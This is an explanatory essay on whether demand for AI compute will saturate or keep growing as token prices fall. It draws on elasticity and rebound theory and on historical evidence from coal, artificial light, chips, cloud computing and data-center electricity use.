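# Will demand for AI compute saturate or keep growing as AI gets cheaper?

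## What do saturation and rebound mean for AI compute?

AI compute is the work that chips do to train and run artificial intelligence models. Running a model gets cheaper every year, while technology companies have begun to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers. The research group Epoch AI argues in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that whether this building boom is a bubble depends largely on whether there is enough demand for the new capacity. Buyers might find that they have all the AI they want, so that further savings only reduce what they spend. Economists call this saturation. Lower prices might instead make so many new uses worthwhile that total consumption grows despite the savings, which is a strong case of what economists call rebound.

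Much of the disagreement comes from the word "demand", which can mean the number of people using AI, the amount of text processed, the number of chips running or the dollars paid. Some of these can rise while others fall.

### Tokens, compute and dollars

AI companies count and bill text in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, and 100 tokens make about 75 English words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Input tokens are what the customer sends, such as a question, a document or code. Output tokens are what the model generates, including the reasoning it writes out before its visible answer. Customers pay the output rate for these reasoning tokens too. Cached tokens are input that the provider has already processed and stored, and it discounts them heavily when a later request reuses them.

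In late 2026, OpenAI's rate card for enterprise customers lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much as Sol in every category and GPT-6 Luna a twentieth as much, so Astra costs 100 times as much as Luna. Caching reduces the price of input tenfold on these models and fortyfold on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which the *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists at $8 per million fresh input tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens.

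Epoch AI represents agents (models that work through a task in many steps, repeatedly calling tools and themselves) with a request of 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. On GPT-6 Sol, this request costs 6 cents if none of the input is cached and 1.7 cents if 24,000 of the input tokens come from the cache. Caching therefore lowers the blended price, meaning spending divided by tokens, from $2.31 to $0.65 per million tokens, even though the list prices and the token count stay the same.

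Compute is harder to observe because customers aren't billed for it. Companies use it for training and inference. Training builds a model, and the developer pays for it before making the first sale. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts that cost at between $1 million and $400 million per model. Inference runs the finished model, and its cost recurs with every request. Customers' token counts measure inference but not training.

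Even within inference, the compute needed per token varies. Epoch AI counts about two operations per token for each active parameter, plus a term that grows with the length of the text the model has to take into account. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model, and many models activate only some of them at a time. Du gives the example of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose design alone cuts compute per token 18-fold, because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

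The length of requests matters about as much. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). They could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens per request, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, with 128,000. Counting input tokens as well shrinks the gap to a factor of about three, because the long requests consist almost entirely of input. The total number of tokens processed is therefore a poor guide to how many chips are needed.

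Token counts also don't measure how much work gets done. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries. A customer who switches to such a model may get more done with fewer tokens.

### How spending responds to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, write it as a positive number, ε, and use the standard terms: demand is elastic if ε is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1. The simplest demand curve keeps ε the same at every price:

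Q = A·p^(−ε)

Here Q is the number of tokens bought, p is the price per token, and A stands for everything else that affects demand. Spending is price times quantity, or A·p^(1−ε). If ε is above 1, the exponent is negative, so spending rises as the price falls. Spending falls with the price if ε is below 1 and does not change if ε is exactly 1.

Suppose the price falls tenfold. Each cell below gives the new level as a multiple of the old one.

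| ε | Tokens | Token spending | Compute, if efficiency explains the whole price fall | Compute, if cheaper chips or thinner margins explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 32 |

The two compute columns differ because prices can fall for different reasons. If providers learn to produce a token with a tenth of the compute, 3.2 times the tokens need 0.32 times the compute, and compute use changes in proportion to spending. If chips get cheaper or providers accept lower profits, each token takes as much compute as before, and compute use changes in proportion to tokens. In practice, price declines combine these causes. If ε is 0.5 and efficiency and cheaper chips each contribute a factor of 3.2 to a tenfold price decline, compute use stays the same while spending drops by two thirds.

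Some writers assume that demand for AI is elastic. For example, *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining, predicts that demand for inference will be strictly elastic because lower prices make new uses possible. Early estimates by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* put short-run elasticities just above one, which would make demand only slightly elastic.

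When one model gets cheaper, customers switch to it from its rivals, so its sales can jump while total AI usage barely changes. Whether data centers will fill up depends instead on the market elasticity, which is how much all AI usage responds to a general fall in AI prices.

Usage never saturates on the constant-elasticity curve, because every tenfold price fall multiplies tokens by the same factor. Hull and Sattath also work with a straight-line curve, on which usage does saturate. In one of their examples, buyers take 1 unit at a price of $1, and ε starts at 3. When the price has fallen by a third, they take 2 units, ε is down to 1 and spending peaks at 1.33 times its starting level. When the price has fallen by two thirds, they take 3 units, ε is one third and spending is back to its starting level. If the good were free, they would take 4 units. An analyst who saw only that usage doubled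 after the price fell by a third would fit a constant elasticity of about 1.7 and predict 6.5 units, instead of 3, when the price had fallen by two thirds. So even good evidence that demand is elastic today does not settle whether it will stay elastic after the next few price falls.

### Lower prices and better models

When AI gets cheaper, buyers move along the demand curve, buying more only because the price is lower. Better models, newly discovered uses and new users shift the curve itself, so that people buy more at any given price. In the formula, a price cut changes p and a shift changes A. Public arguments about AI demand often confuse the two, although introductory textbooks such as eCampusOntario's *Introduction to Supply & Demand* (2023) teach the distinction.

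The confusion is easy to fall into because prices and models change at the same time. If prices fall tenfold over some period and token use rises 32-fold, attributing the whole rise to price gives an ε of 1.5. But the data would look the same if ε were 0.5 and better models had raised A tenfold. Spending rises 3.2-fold in both cases. If prices then fell tenfold again while models stayed the same, spending would more than triple with an ε of 1.5 but drop by two thirds with an ε of 0.5.

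*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, a 2026 paper, presents a mathematical model of the shift. In it, the price buyers will pay for a token falls as more tokens are offered for sale and rises with the quality of the LLM, because a better LLM can do a wider range of tasks. A separate parameter sets how quickly further gains in quality stop raising that price.

*Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025) collects statements by industry leaders on the subject. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "lower prices lead to much more use", which is compatible with any of the elasticities in the table. Even at ε of 0.5, a tenfold price fall more than triples use, though the industry's revenue falls by two thirds. Satya Nadella of Microsoft predicted that use would "skyrocket" as AI became "more efficient and accessible", which doesn't separate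 the effect of lower prices from the effect of having more users.

*State of AI* (2026) examines 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. It describes overall demand as inelastic, but also reports "some evidence" of a Jevons paradox in cheap models whose traffic rose sharply. Some of that traffic may have moved from more expensive models, and some may reflect better quality at the same price. Comparing models cannot separate these effects from new use that lower prices made worthwhile.

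Even detailed price data may not show how usage responds to price. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, as the quality-adjusted price fell. That pattern is consistent with lower prices increasing usage, but the estimated effect of price changed sign depending on the statistical method, because developers send their more complex work to the more capable models.

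One way around the problem is to treat quality gains as cuts in a quality-adjusted price, as Narayanan and Pace do. If a better model finishes a job in half the attempts, the cost per job halves even if the price per token stays the same. This works well for jobs that older models could already do. But a job that no model could do last year has no earlier price for comparison, so the new demand has to count as a shift in the demand curve.

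### Rebound and the Jevons paradox

The idea of rebound comes from the study of energy. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2014) defines it as the percentage of a forecast energy saving that is lost because of how people respond to the efficiency gain. In the paper's example, replacing an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year with a more efficient one should save 10 kilowatt-hours. If the owner runs the new one more because it is cheaper to run, and this uses up 1 of the 10, the rebound is 10%.

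For small changes in efficiency, this percentage is just the elasticity, so an ε of 0.5 means that half of the saving disappears. This rule doesn't hold for large changes. A tenfold gain in the efficiency of AI models would save 90% of the compute if usage stayed the same. With an ε of 0.5 it saves 68%, so the rebound is 24%, and with an ε of 1.5 the rebound is 340%. For a change of any size, if ε is above 1, the rebound exceeds 100% and total use of the resource rises when efficiency improves. This is called the Jevons paradox, or backfire, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that economical use of fuel increases consumption. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his response to the opposite view: "The very contrary is the truth."

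*The Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006) separates three kinds of rebound. Direct rebound is extra use of the same service, as when AI coding gets cheaper and a company has AI write more code. Indirect rebound comes from spending the savings on something else. A household with a more efficient boiler might spend them on an overseas holiday, which also uses energy. A company with a smaller coding bill might spend them on AI video, or on office furniture, which needs hardly any compute. Economy-wide rebound comes from changes in prices and growth. Cheaper software makes other goods cheaper to produce, the economy expands, and some of the extra income is spent on compute. The demand curve for a single use of AI includes only direct rebound, which is one reason a modest elasticity for coding or customer service would not rule out a large overall increase in demand for compute.

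Gillingham and colleagues' warning, "No Causality, No Rebound", is quite relevant to AI. A rise in energy use is rebound only if an efficiency gain caused it, and not if it happened because incomes grew or someone invented a new appliance. They also distinguish efficiency gains that leave everything else about a product unchanged from those that come with other changes, as they nearly always do in a new AI model.

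### Four kinds of saturation

Dimitropoulos and Sorrell break energy use down into the number of devices, their size and how much people run them. The total response to better efficiency is the sum of these parts' responses. Similarly, spending on AI equals the number of users times the tokens each one uses times the average price per token. Any of these can stop growing while the others keep growing.

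Saturation is easiest to picture in the number of users, since there are only so many people and companies. But this kind limits demand for compute the least, because existing users can always do more with AI.

A person's use of AI saturates when another answer or page of code is no longer worth even its low price. In home heating, Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect rebound to decline rapidly once rooms are warmer than 22°C, and note that poorer households, whose homes start out colder, show larger rebounds. By analogy, a company that has barely begun to use AI should respond more to a price cut than one that already uses it for everything it can think of.

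Even while token use climbs, customers may decide that last year's model is good enough and refuse to pay extra for a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Their work would then move to small, cheap and open-weight models. The hundredfold price gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna indicates that OpenAI still expects some customers to pay a great deal for capability, though the prices don't show how many do.

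Total spending on AI stops growing when usage rises only enough to offset falling prices. In Narayanan and Pace's model, buyers divide a fixed budget between AI and human work. As AI's share of that budget approaches 100%, the price elasticity of demand for AI falls toward 1. After that, token use keeps growing as prices fall, but spending grows only if the economy does.

Investors care about total spending. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic would together need annual revenue of $2.79 trillion in ten years to justify their spring 2026 valuations, or $733 billion with a lower discount rate and higher margins. To earn that revenue by selling access to models, the companies would need more customers or more spending per customer, and a shareholder need not care which. Revenue would not grow if customers used a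 hundred times as many tokens at a hundredth of the price.

AI progress depends more on willingness to pay for capability. The premium customers pay for a better model is the commercial return on training one, and it can last long after the number of users levels off. Flat total spending would slow progress but not stop it, because a constant budget buys more compute each year as chips improve, and better methods get more out of the same compute. If spending kept rising but nearly all of it went to cheap models that were already good enough, data center owners could do very well while developers had little commercial reason to train the next frontier model.

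## What happened to energy use when energy services became cheaper?

Energy has the longest record of how buyers respond when they can get more out of a resource. The record covers coal, steam and lighting from the eighteenth century onward, and whole economies in recent decades. Demand grew faster than prices fell in some periods and more slowly in others.

### Jevons on coal

Jevons wrote *The Coal Question* (1865) because he feared that Britain would run out of cheap coal. He thought better engines and furnaces would use up the supply faster, though many people at the time expected them to make it last longer. If a blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, he argued, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron falls, customers buy more, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. If coal use did not rise in ironmaking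 itself, he expected cheaper iron to stimulate other industries that burned coal.

He made an exception for households. He thought coal saved in the home would mostly stay in the ground for later generations. Homes burned about a third of Britain's coal, so his argument applied to the other two thirds, which went to ironworks, factories and engines.

Jevons took his main figures from Scotland, where ironmasters began blowing hot air into their furnaces instead of cold. This cut the coal they needed per ton of iron from seven tons to between two and two and a half. Output rose from 37,500 tons of iron in 1830 to 1,160,000 in 1863. Jevons concluded that coal use had risen tenfold; his figures give a range of 8.8-fold to 11-fold.

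Coal use rose after efficiency improved, but the figures don't show how much of the rise efficiency caused. Iron output grew 31-fold while coal per ton fell 3.5-fold. Because coal was only part of the cost of iron, the price elasticity of demand for Scottish iron would have to be above 2.7 for the coal saving alone to explain this growth. Output had already nearly doubled in the decade before 1830, and good ore and the new market created by railways also helped. Scottish producers also took business from English ones, threatening some districts with closure, so Scotland's coal use could rise tenfold without Britain's doing the same. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) recounts that John Maynard Keynes later called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated."

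The history of the steam engine supports the mechanism better. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. In Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Engineers then raised the work done per bushel of coal ten- or fifteenfold in less than a century, which made steam worthwhile for draining mines, driving mills and supplying towns with water. Jevons also listed uses that depended on further improvements, including steam plows, sewage pumping and the replacement of sailing ships.

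### Substitution and income

From 1980 the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes revived the argument that efficiency improvements can raise a whole economy's energy use. Harry Saunders formally stated this argument, known as the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate, in 1992. Hull and Sattath credit him with identifying the conditions under which it is true.

Models in this tradition treat an efficiency gain as a fall in the price of "effective energy", meaning the useful work that fuel does. Companies respond by substituting effective energy for labor and other inputs. Production also gets cheaper, so the economy produces more. Energy use rises if these two responses together outweigh the original energy saving.

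Borenstein (2015), in *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound and Some Implications*, divides rebound into a substitution effect and an income effect. Suppose a household buys a more efficient car. Driving is now cheaper compared with taking the train, so the household drives more, which is the substitution effect. It also has money left over, and may spend some of it on longer trips, which is the income effect. A standard result in economics gives the size of each part:

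ε = substitution effect + (share of budget × income elasticity)

The income elasticity is the percentage rise in use for each 1% rise in income. If a household spends 2% of its budget on a service and its income elasticity is 2, the income effect adds only 0.04 to ε. So when a service takes up a small part of the budget, a large rebound has to come almost entirely from substitution.

### How large is rebound?

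For a single household service in a rich country, rebound is usually well below 100%. A 2007 review by Steve Sorrell put direct rebound at roughly 10% to 30% for driving and for home heating. Most studies of direct rebound infer it from how people respond to fuel costs, or compare energy use before and after an upgrade. For household lighting, *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) cites a range of 5% to 20% from an earlier survey, and a study of poor rural households in India in the 1990s that found a rebound of 50% to 200%.

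Rebound across a whole economy is larger and much harder to measure. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) covers 33 estimates, found through keyword searches rather than a systematic review.

| Method | Number of studies | Average rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Computable general equilibrium models | 21 | 58% |
| Other models of the economy | 4 | 62% |
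| Statistical analysis of historical data | 4 | 104% |
| Growth accounting | 4 | 46% |

A computable general equilibrium model is a set of equations for all the industries and households in an economy. Researchers run it with and without an efficiency gain and compare energy use. Growth accounting is a way to estimate how much of an economy's growth came from better technology, and then how much energy the output from that growth required.

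The averages are fairly similar, but individual results vary widely. In the general equilibrium studies, estimates range from about 12% to more than 200% depending on the assumptions. An especially important assumption is how easily companies can substitute energy for other inputs, which modelers choose with little evidence. Results also depend on where researchers draw the boundary. Similar models give a rebound above 100% for Scotland but only about 30% for the United Kingdom, largely because Scotland can sell its spare electricity to England and Wales. Results from the statistical studies vary at least as much. One produced estimates for individual countries from −2,716% for Brazil to 636% for Indonesia, which Brockway and colleagues call implausible. They also think growth accounting almost certainly underestimates rebound because it leaves out several of the ways rebound occurs.

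They give particular weight to two studies. One used a model of the world economy with 20 regions and 41 industries to simulate planned efficiency policies, and found a rebound of about 50% by 2030. The other, by Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern, used monthly and quarterly US data from 1973 to 2016. It treated changes in energy use that neither output nor energy prices could explain as changes in efficiency, then tracked energy use afterward. After four years the energy savings had disappeared, a rebound of about 100%.

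Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings from efficiency improvements. The Jevons paradox requires a rebound above 100%, and only a minority of estimates are clearly that high. The better studies suggest that efficiency in modern economies saves some energy or none, rather than raising consumption.

### Two centuries of light

Artificial light is the best case for studying how elasticity changes over time, because its price fell so far and the records go back so long. William Nordhaus showed in 1996 that the price of light had fallen much more than the prices of candles, gas and electricity, because lamps kept improving. Token prices similarly understate how much cheaper AI has become if a better model does more with each token.

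Fouquet and Pearson used Nordhaus's measurements of lamps to reconstruct the price and consumption of light in Britain. Consumption is measured in lumen-hours; a wax candle gives about 13 lumens and a 60-watt bulb about 700. The table shows their data and estimates, along with spending figures calculated from them. All money is in pounds at 2000 prices, and each elasticity is an average for the decade starting in the year shown.

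| | 1800 | 1850 | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million lumen-hours | £8,000 | £2,600 | £250 | £18 | £2.50 |
| Income per person | £1,750 | £1,500 | £3,200 | £5,400 | £17,000 |
| Light per person (thousand lumen-hours) | 1.1 | 13 | 255 | 3,100 | 13,000 |
| Spending on light per person | £9 | £34 | £64 | £56 | £33 |
| Spending as a share of income | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
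| Price elasticity (ε) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Income elasticity | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

In 1800, the average person in Britain used as much light each day as a candle gives in 14 minutes. By 1900, this had risen to the light of one 60-watt bulb burning for an hour, and by 2000 to that of two such bulbs burning day and night.

The price elasticity stayed near 1.2 until the 1840s, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s and dropped below 1 around 1900. It reached a low of 0.4 in the 1940s and then rose to 0.8 in the 1990s. The income elasticity peaked later, at 3.3 in the 1880s and 1890s, and has been 0.3 or less since the 1980s. So cheaper light caused backfire for about 150 years and only partial rebound after that.

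These estimates are rough. Fouquet and Pearson fitted their model to successive 50-year periods and averaged the results, so the figure for 1950 depends on data from the whole twentieth century. For periods around 1850 to 1870, the model produced large negative income elasticities, which they could not explain and left out. They acknowledge that the elasticities may be artefacts of the method.

However, the table shows the shift from elastic to inelastic demand without any statistical model. During the nineteenth century, the price fell 32-fold, income nearly doubled and light use per person rose about 230-fold. If use grew in proportion to income, the price elasticity was 1.4. During the twentieth century, the price fell 100-fold, income rose fivefold and use rose 51-fold. Even if the rise in income contributed nothing, the price elasticity was only 0.85, and if use grew in proportion to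 income, it was 0.5.

The date of the peak is more doubtful. From 1850 to 1900, the price fell tenfold and use per person rose 20-fold. A price elasticity of 1.3 would explain the whole increase even if the doubling of incomes had no effect. Fouquet and Pearson estimate elasticities of 1.4 to 1.7 for those decades and a strong income effect, which together imply a larger increase than occurred. Use grew fastest relative to the fall in price before 1850, when gas was replacing candles.

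They explain the rise and fall by what people used light for. Early in the nineteenth century, it helped people get through chores after dark. Gas then gave middle-class homes enough light to work, study and entertain in the evening, and kerosene later did the same for many poorer households that could not afford gas pipes. These new uses made people want much more light. By about 1950, these activities were an ordinary part of life and most homes had enough light for them. Cost had also stopped being much of an obstacle. When light takes 0.2% of income, halving its price gives hardly anyone a reason to switch on another lamp.

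At 2000 prices, Britain's total spending on light, and so the revenue of the companies that sold it, rose from about £140 million in 1800 to £2.6 billion in 1900. By 2000 it had fallen to £1.9 billion, although the country was far richer than in 1900 and used 74 times as much light. If AI followed the same path, token use could keep growing for decades after AI companies' revenue had peaked.

### When does rebound exceed 100%?

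Iron, steam and early lighting have several things in common that modern household services lack. One is that the resource made up a large share of the cost of what people were buying. A textbook formula for a company's demand for an input shows why this matters:

ε = s·η + (1 − s)·σ

Here s is the input's share of the product's cost, η is the price elasticity of demand for the product, and σ measures how easily the company can substitute the input for others. The formula assumes that the prices of the other inputs don't change. Suppose η is 2 and σ is 0.4. If coal is 40% of the cost of iron, ε is 1.04, and more efficient furnaces slightly increase coal use. If lighting is 5% of the cost of running a factory, ε is 0.48, and better lamps save about half the energy an engineer would expect.

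A large cost share makes backfire more likely only if η is greater than σ. Backfire can still occur when an input's share is tiny if σ is above 1, meaning that companies readily use the input to replace something else. This kind of substitution is probably more relevant to AI. If AI makes up 1% of a company's costs, cheaper AI hardly changes the price of what the company sells, so a large increase in AI use would have to come from replacing labor or other software.

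New uses matter as much as cost shares. Jevons could name industries that would use a cheaper engine. Narayanan and Pace note that later uses of electricity dwarfed lighting, its first use, but many took years to emerge. A similar delay could matter for AI. The price of lighting in Britain took a century to fall 32-fold, which gave people time to build gas networks and change how they spent their evenings. Sam Altman, whom Narayanan and Pace quote, says that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 32-fold fall takes 18 months. Demand could then look inelastic for a while because companies need longer than that to find new uses and reorganize their work around them.

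Backfire is also more likely when people have much less of something than they want. This was true of the Indian households with rebounds of up to 200% and of Britain in 1800. In both cases, people already knew what they lacked, and efficiency made it affordable.

### Efficiency or rising incomes?

One objection to Jevons's argument is that people use more energy because they have become richer, and that efficiency has only slowed the increase. According to Brockway and colleagues, the world's final energy consumption grew by 1.8% a year between 1971 and 2018, while its economic output grew by 3.1% a year. That pattern would fit if efficiency saved a lot of energy but economic growth added even more energy use. The same objection applies to lighting, because in the 1890s a 10% rise in income was associated with about a third more light use.

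Between 1800 and 1850, the use of light per person rose 12-fold even though income per person fell from £1,750 to £1,500, so rising incomes cannot explain the increase. Lower prices may not fully explain it either, because gaslight was also safer than candles and many towns were getting it for the first time.

Jevons thought that efficiency had made Britain rich, because its whole industrial system had grown out of successive savings of fuel. If so, some of the energy that people use because they are richer is rebound too. This is plausible for steam power, which ran mines, mills and railways, but it doesn't hold for lighting. Fouquet and Pearson found that income influenced the use of light but not the other way round, which is to be expected because spending on light never exceeded a few percent of income.

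The American study by Bruns, Moneta and Stern comes closest to separating the two explanations because it isolates changes in energy use that did not come from changes in output or prices. Its rebound of about 100% means that efficiency gains left energy use roughly where it would have been without them, so any growth beyond that level had some other cause.

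## What happened when computing and communications became cheaper?

Computing is a closer precedent for AI than energy is. Its price fell further in a few decades than the price of light did in two centuries, and AI runs on the same kinds of chips, data centers and networks.

### Chips and the devices that use them

Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted in 1975 that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. The price of a chip rose much more slowly, so the cost of a transistor roughly halved every two years. Computer memory got cheaper even faster, falling from about $100 per megabyte in 1990 to one or two cents in 2010.

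World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, collects chipmakers' sales figures. The table compares them with the World Bank's figures for world economic output, both in dollars not adjusted for inflation.

| | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales (billions) | $50 | $204 | $298 | $440 | $630 |
| Share of world output | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

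Chip sales quadrupled in the 1990s, while the world economy grew by half. If the price of computation halved every two years and its use otherwise grew in line with income, the price elasticity of demand was about 1.3. From 2000 to 2024, chip sales and world output both tripled, so buyers spent the same share of their income on chips while getting far more computation. If use again otherwise grew in line with income, the elasticity was almost exactly 1, however fast prices fell.

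The price effect in these figures includes everything that income doesn't explain, such as the effect of inventing the web and the smartphone, so the true price elasticities were probably lower.

Individual products did saturate. Annual PC sales peaked at around 360 million in 2011 and had fallen to about 260 million by 2018, although PCs kept improving. Sales recovered during the pandemic, then dropped again. Smartphone sales grew from about 120 million in 2007 to nearly 1.5 billion in 2016, then leveled off. By then most people who wanted a phone had one and were keeping it longer.

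The number of servers, the computers that fill data centers, also plateaued. The number installed in the US started growing in 2017, as servers with graphics chips for AI became a significant part of the stock, according to *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) counts 16.3 million US servers in 2018, nearly all conventional, and 30.9 million in 2024, of which 4.2 million had AI chips.

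Total chip sales kept growing because sales of a new product usually rose before sales of the old one had fallen much. The products also increased demand for each other. A phone relies on data centers for most of what it does, so a billion new phones created more work for data centers.

AI could develop in the same way, with chatbot use leveling off while coding agents or video generation become the main source of growth. But nobody in 1990 could have counted on the smartphone, and sales can drop before the next product takes off. Chip sales fell by a third in 2001, to $139 billion, and did not pass their 2000 level until 2004, even though prices were falling the whole time.

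Counting units can also make demand seem to be saturating when expected spending is rising. Smith and colleagues found that recent industry forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 were as much as 50% lower than earlier ones, while revenue forecasts had risen substantially. Part of the change comes from how forecasters define a unit, but buyers are also moving to fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips.

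### Renting computers

Since 2006 companies have been able to rent computing from Amazon by the hour instead of buying servers. This is called the "public cloud", and most companies buy AI this way today. Amazon rents out virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer but usually shares a physical server with others.

Jiang, Lee and Zomaya (2016), in *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, found that worldwide demand was "extremely inelastic" for buying servers and for renting them in the traditional way, but "modestly elastic" for the public cloud. According to Hull and Sattath, the paper estimated an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud servers in 2013, which means that halving the price would raise spending by 15%.

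The later estimates that Hull and Sattath collect are lower. Jin, Peng and Wang (2026) estimated how purchases of each group of virtual machines responded to that group's own price. Their average estimates range from 0.63 to 0.94, and the estimate was slightly above 1 for only one category of large customers. Brand and colleagues (2025) estimated about 0.5 in a market where customers choose between on-demand machines at a fixed price and cheaper spot machines, which the provider can take back when it needs them. At 0.5, halving the price cuts spending by 29%.

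These numbers may be declining because demand matured, as it did for lighting. In 2013, lower cloud prices could still lead companies to move work out of their own server rooms, but by the 2020s much of that work had already moved. However, the three studies cover different customers and different choices, so the decline could also come from differences in method.

The low estimates could be too high for the whole market, because customers switch between machines, or too low, because customers may take years to respond. *Sticky Consumers and Cloud Welfare* (Jin, 2026) appears to describe the same project as Jin's study with Peng and Wang. Jin used a provider's records of individual customers to study moves between products in the same series and data center, where switching should have been easy. Many customers still stayed with inferior machines, mainly because of frictions inside their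 own organizations. Jin estimates that this inertia cost the provider 58% of its potential revenue, because customers who moved to better technology would have used more of it.

AI customers may also be slow to take up a cheaper, better model, though developers often assume they will do so at once. Switching models can be as simple as changing a line of code, but switching was also easy for the cloud customers in Jin's study. An elasticity measured over a few months could therefore miss a large part of the eventual response.

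Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to $108 billion in 2024. With an elasticity below 1, price cuts alone would have reduced revenue, so the growth must have come mostly from shifts in demand, as companies closed their own server rooms and built applications they would not have built before. AI revenue could likewise rise for decades even if demand is inelastic, but only if new customers and new uses keep arriving.

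### Why data-center electricity stayed flat, then surged

Electricity use shows what happened to the physical resources behind all this computing. From 2010 to 2018, the number of applications running on the world's servers grew more than sixfold, internet traffic more than tenfold and data storage 25-fold. Electricity use rose by only about 6%, to 205 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 1% of the world's total, according to Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*

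They give three reasons. Servers and storage drives became more efficient. Virtual machines let one server run many applications, where before, each might have had a mostly idle server to itself. And companies moved their work to very large data centers, which use much less electricity for cooling. Shehabi and colleagues add that servers came to use less power while idle.

The chapter *The Rise of Cloud Computing* points out that fuller servers also reduce the equipment needed for a given amount of computing. That is one possible reason the cloud boom didn't produce a matching boom in equipment purchases. The other possible reason is that cloud companies had begun designing and assembling their own equipment.

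Electricity use stayed roughly flat for eight years because two large, partly independent trends happened to cancel out. Electricity per application fell by more than 80%, and growth in the number of applications used up the whole saving. This looks like a rebound of slightly over 100%, but few of the added applications existed because servers used less electricity. Hundreds of millions of people came online, and chips got cheaper for reasons that had little to do with power.

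Efficiency gains offset growth in computing only temporarily. US data centers roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that use held steady at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, then rose to 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. In a later report, Smith and colleagues give slightly lower historical figures and estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity.

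Shehabi and colleagues attribute the change mainly to servers with AI chips, which do a new kind of work and draw far more power than conventional ones. Two of the earlier savings were also running out, since a company can fill an idle server or move out of an inefficient building only once. In Northwestern University's *Data Centers Use Less Energy Than You Think* (2020), Masanet expected the remaining efficiency potential to last "several more years" and warned of a possible sharp rise later in the decade.

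Data centre electricity use also grew worldwide, by about 12% a year from 2017 to reach 415 TWh in 2024, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited in *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026). It grew by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency projects that use will nearly double, from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030.

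AI-focused data centers grew much faster than other data centers. Their electricity use rose 50% in 2025, according to the trade outlet Enlit's report on IEA research, even though the power needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If these data centers had only run an unchanged mix of tasks, they would have had to run 15 times as many to use that much electricity. But they also train models, and users have moved to tasks that need more computing, so the number of tasks probably grew less than that.

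Forecasters overestimated data centers' electricity use while it was flat and underestimated it when it began to rise. Some assumed that electricity use would grow with internet traffic and concluded that it had doubled since 2010. One widely repeated figure for the emissions from watching Netflix implied that Netflix's data centers alone used 370 TWh a year, 1.8 times as much as all the world's data centers. Berkeley Lab's researchers instead counted the equipment and its power use, and they were right about the flat years. But as Data Center Dynamics reports, actual US use in 2018 was higher than in any scenario of the lab's 2016 report, which had not anticipated the growth of AI servers.

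The flat years show that demand for computing can multiply while the physical resources behind it barely grow, if there is enough slack to use up. AI servers may have such slack now. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030, servers running finished AI models will use on average only 20% of their maximum computing capability, compared with 80% for servers training models. Raising the 20% figure would let providers sell more tokens from the same chips. They could not raise it to 100% in practice, because running a model is often limited by how fast memory can supply data to the chip, and because providers need spare capacity for busy hours.

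Still, Smith and colleagues expect electricity use to keep growing. Their central estimate for the US in 2030 is 649 TWh, more than three times the 2024 figure, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The estimate is based on forecasts of chip shipments, so it mainly reflects buyers' and manufacturers' plans. If customers wanted less AI than expected, companies would already have bought many of the chips by the time they found out.

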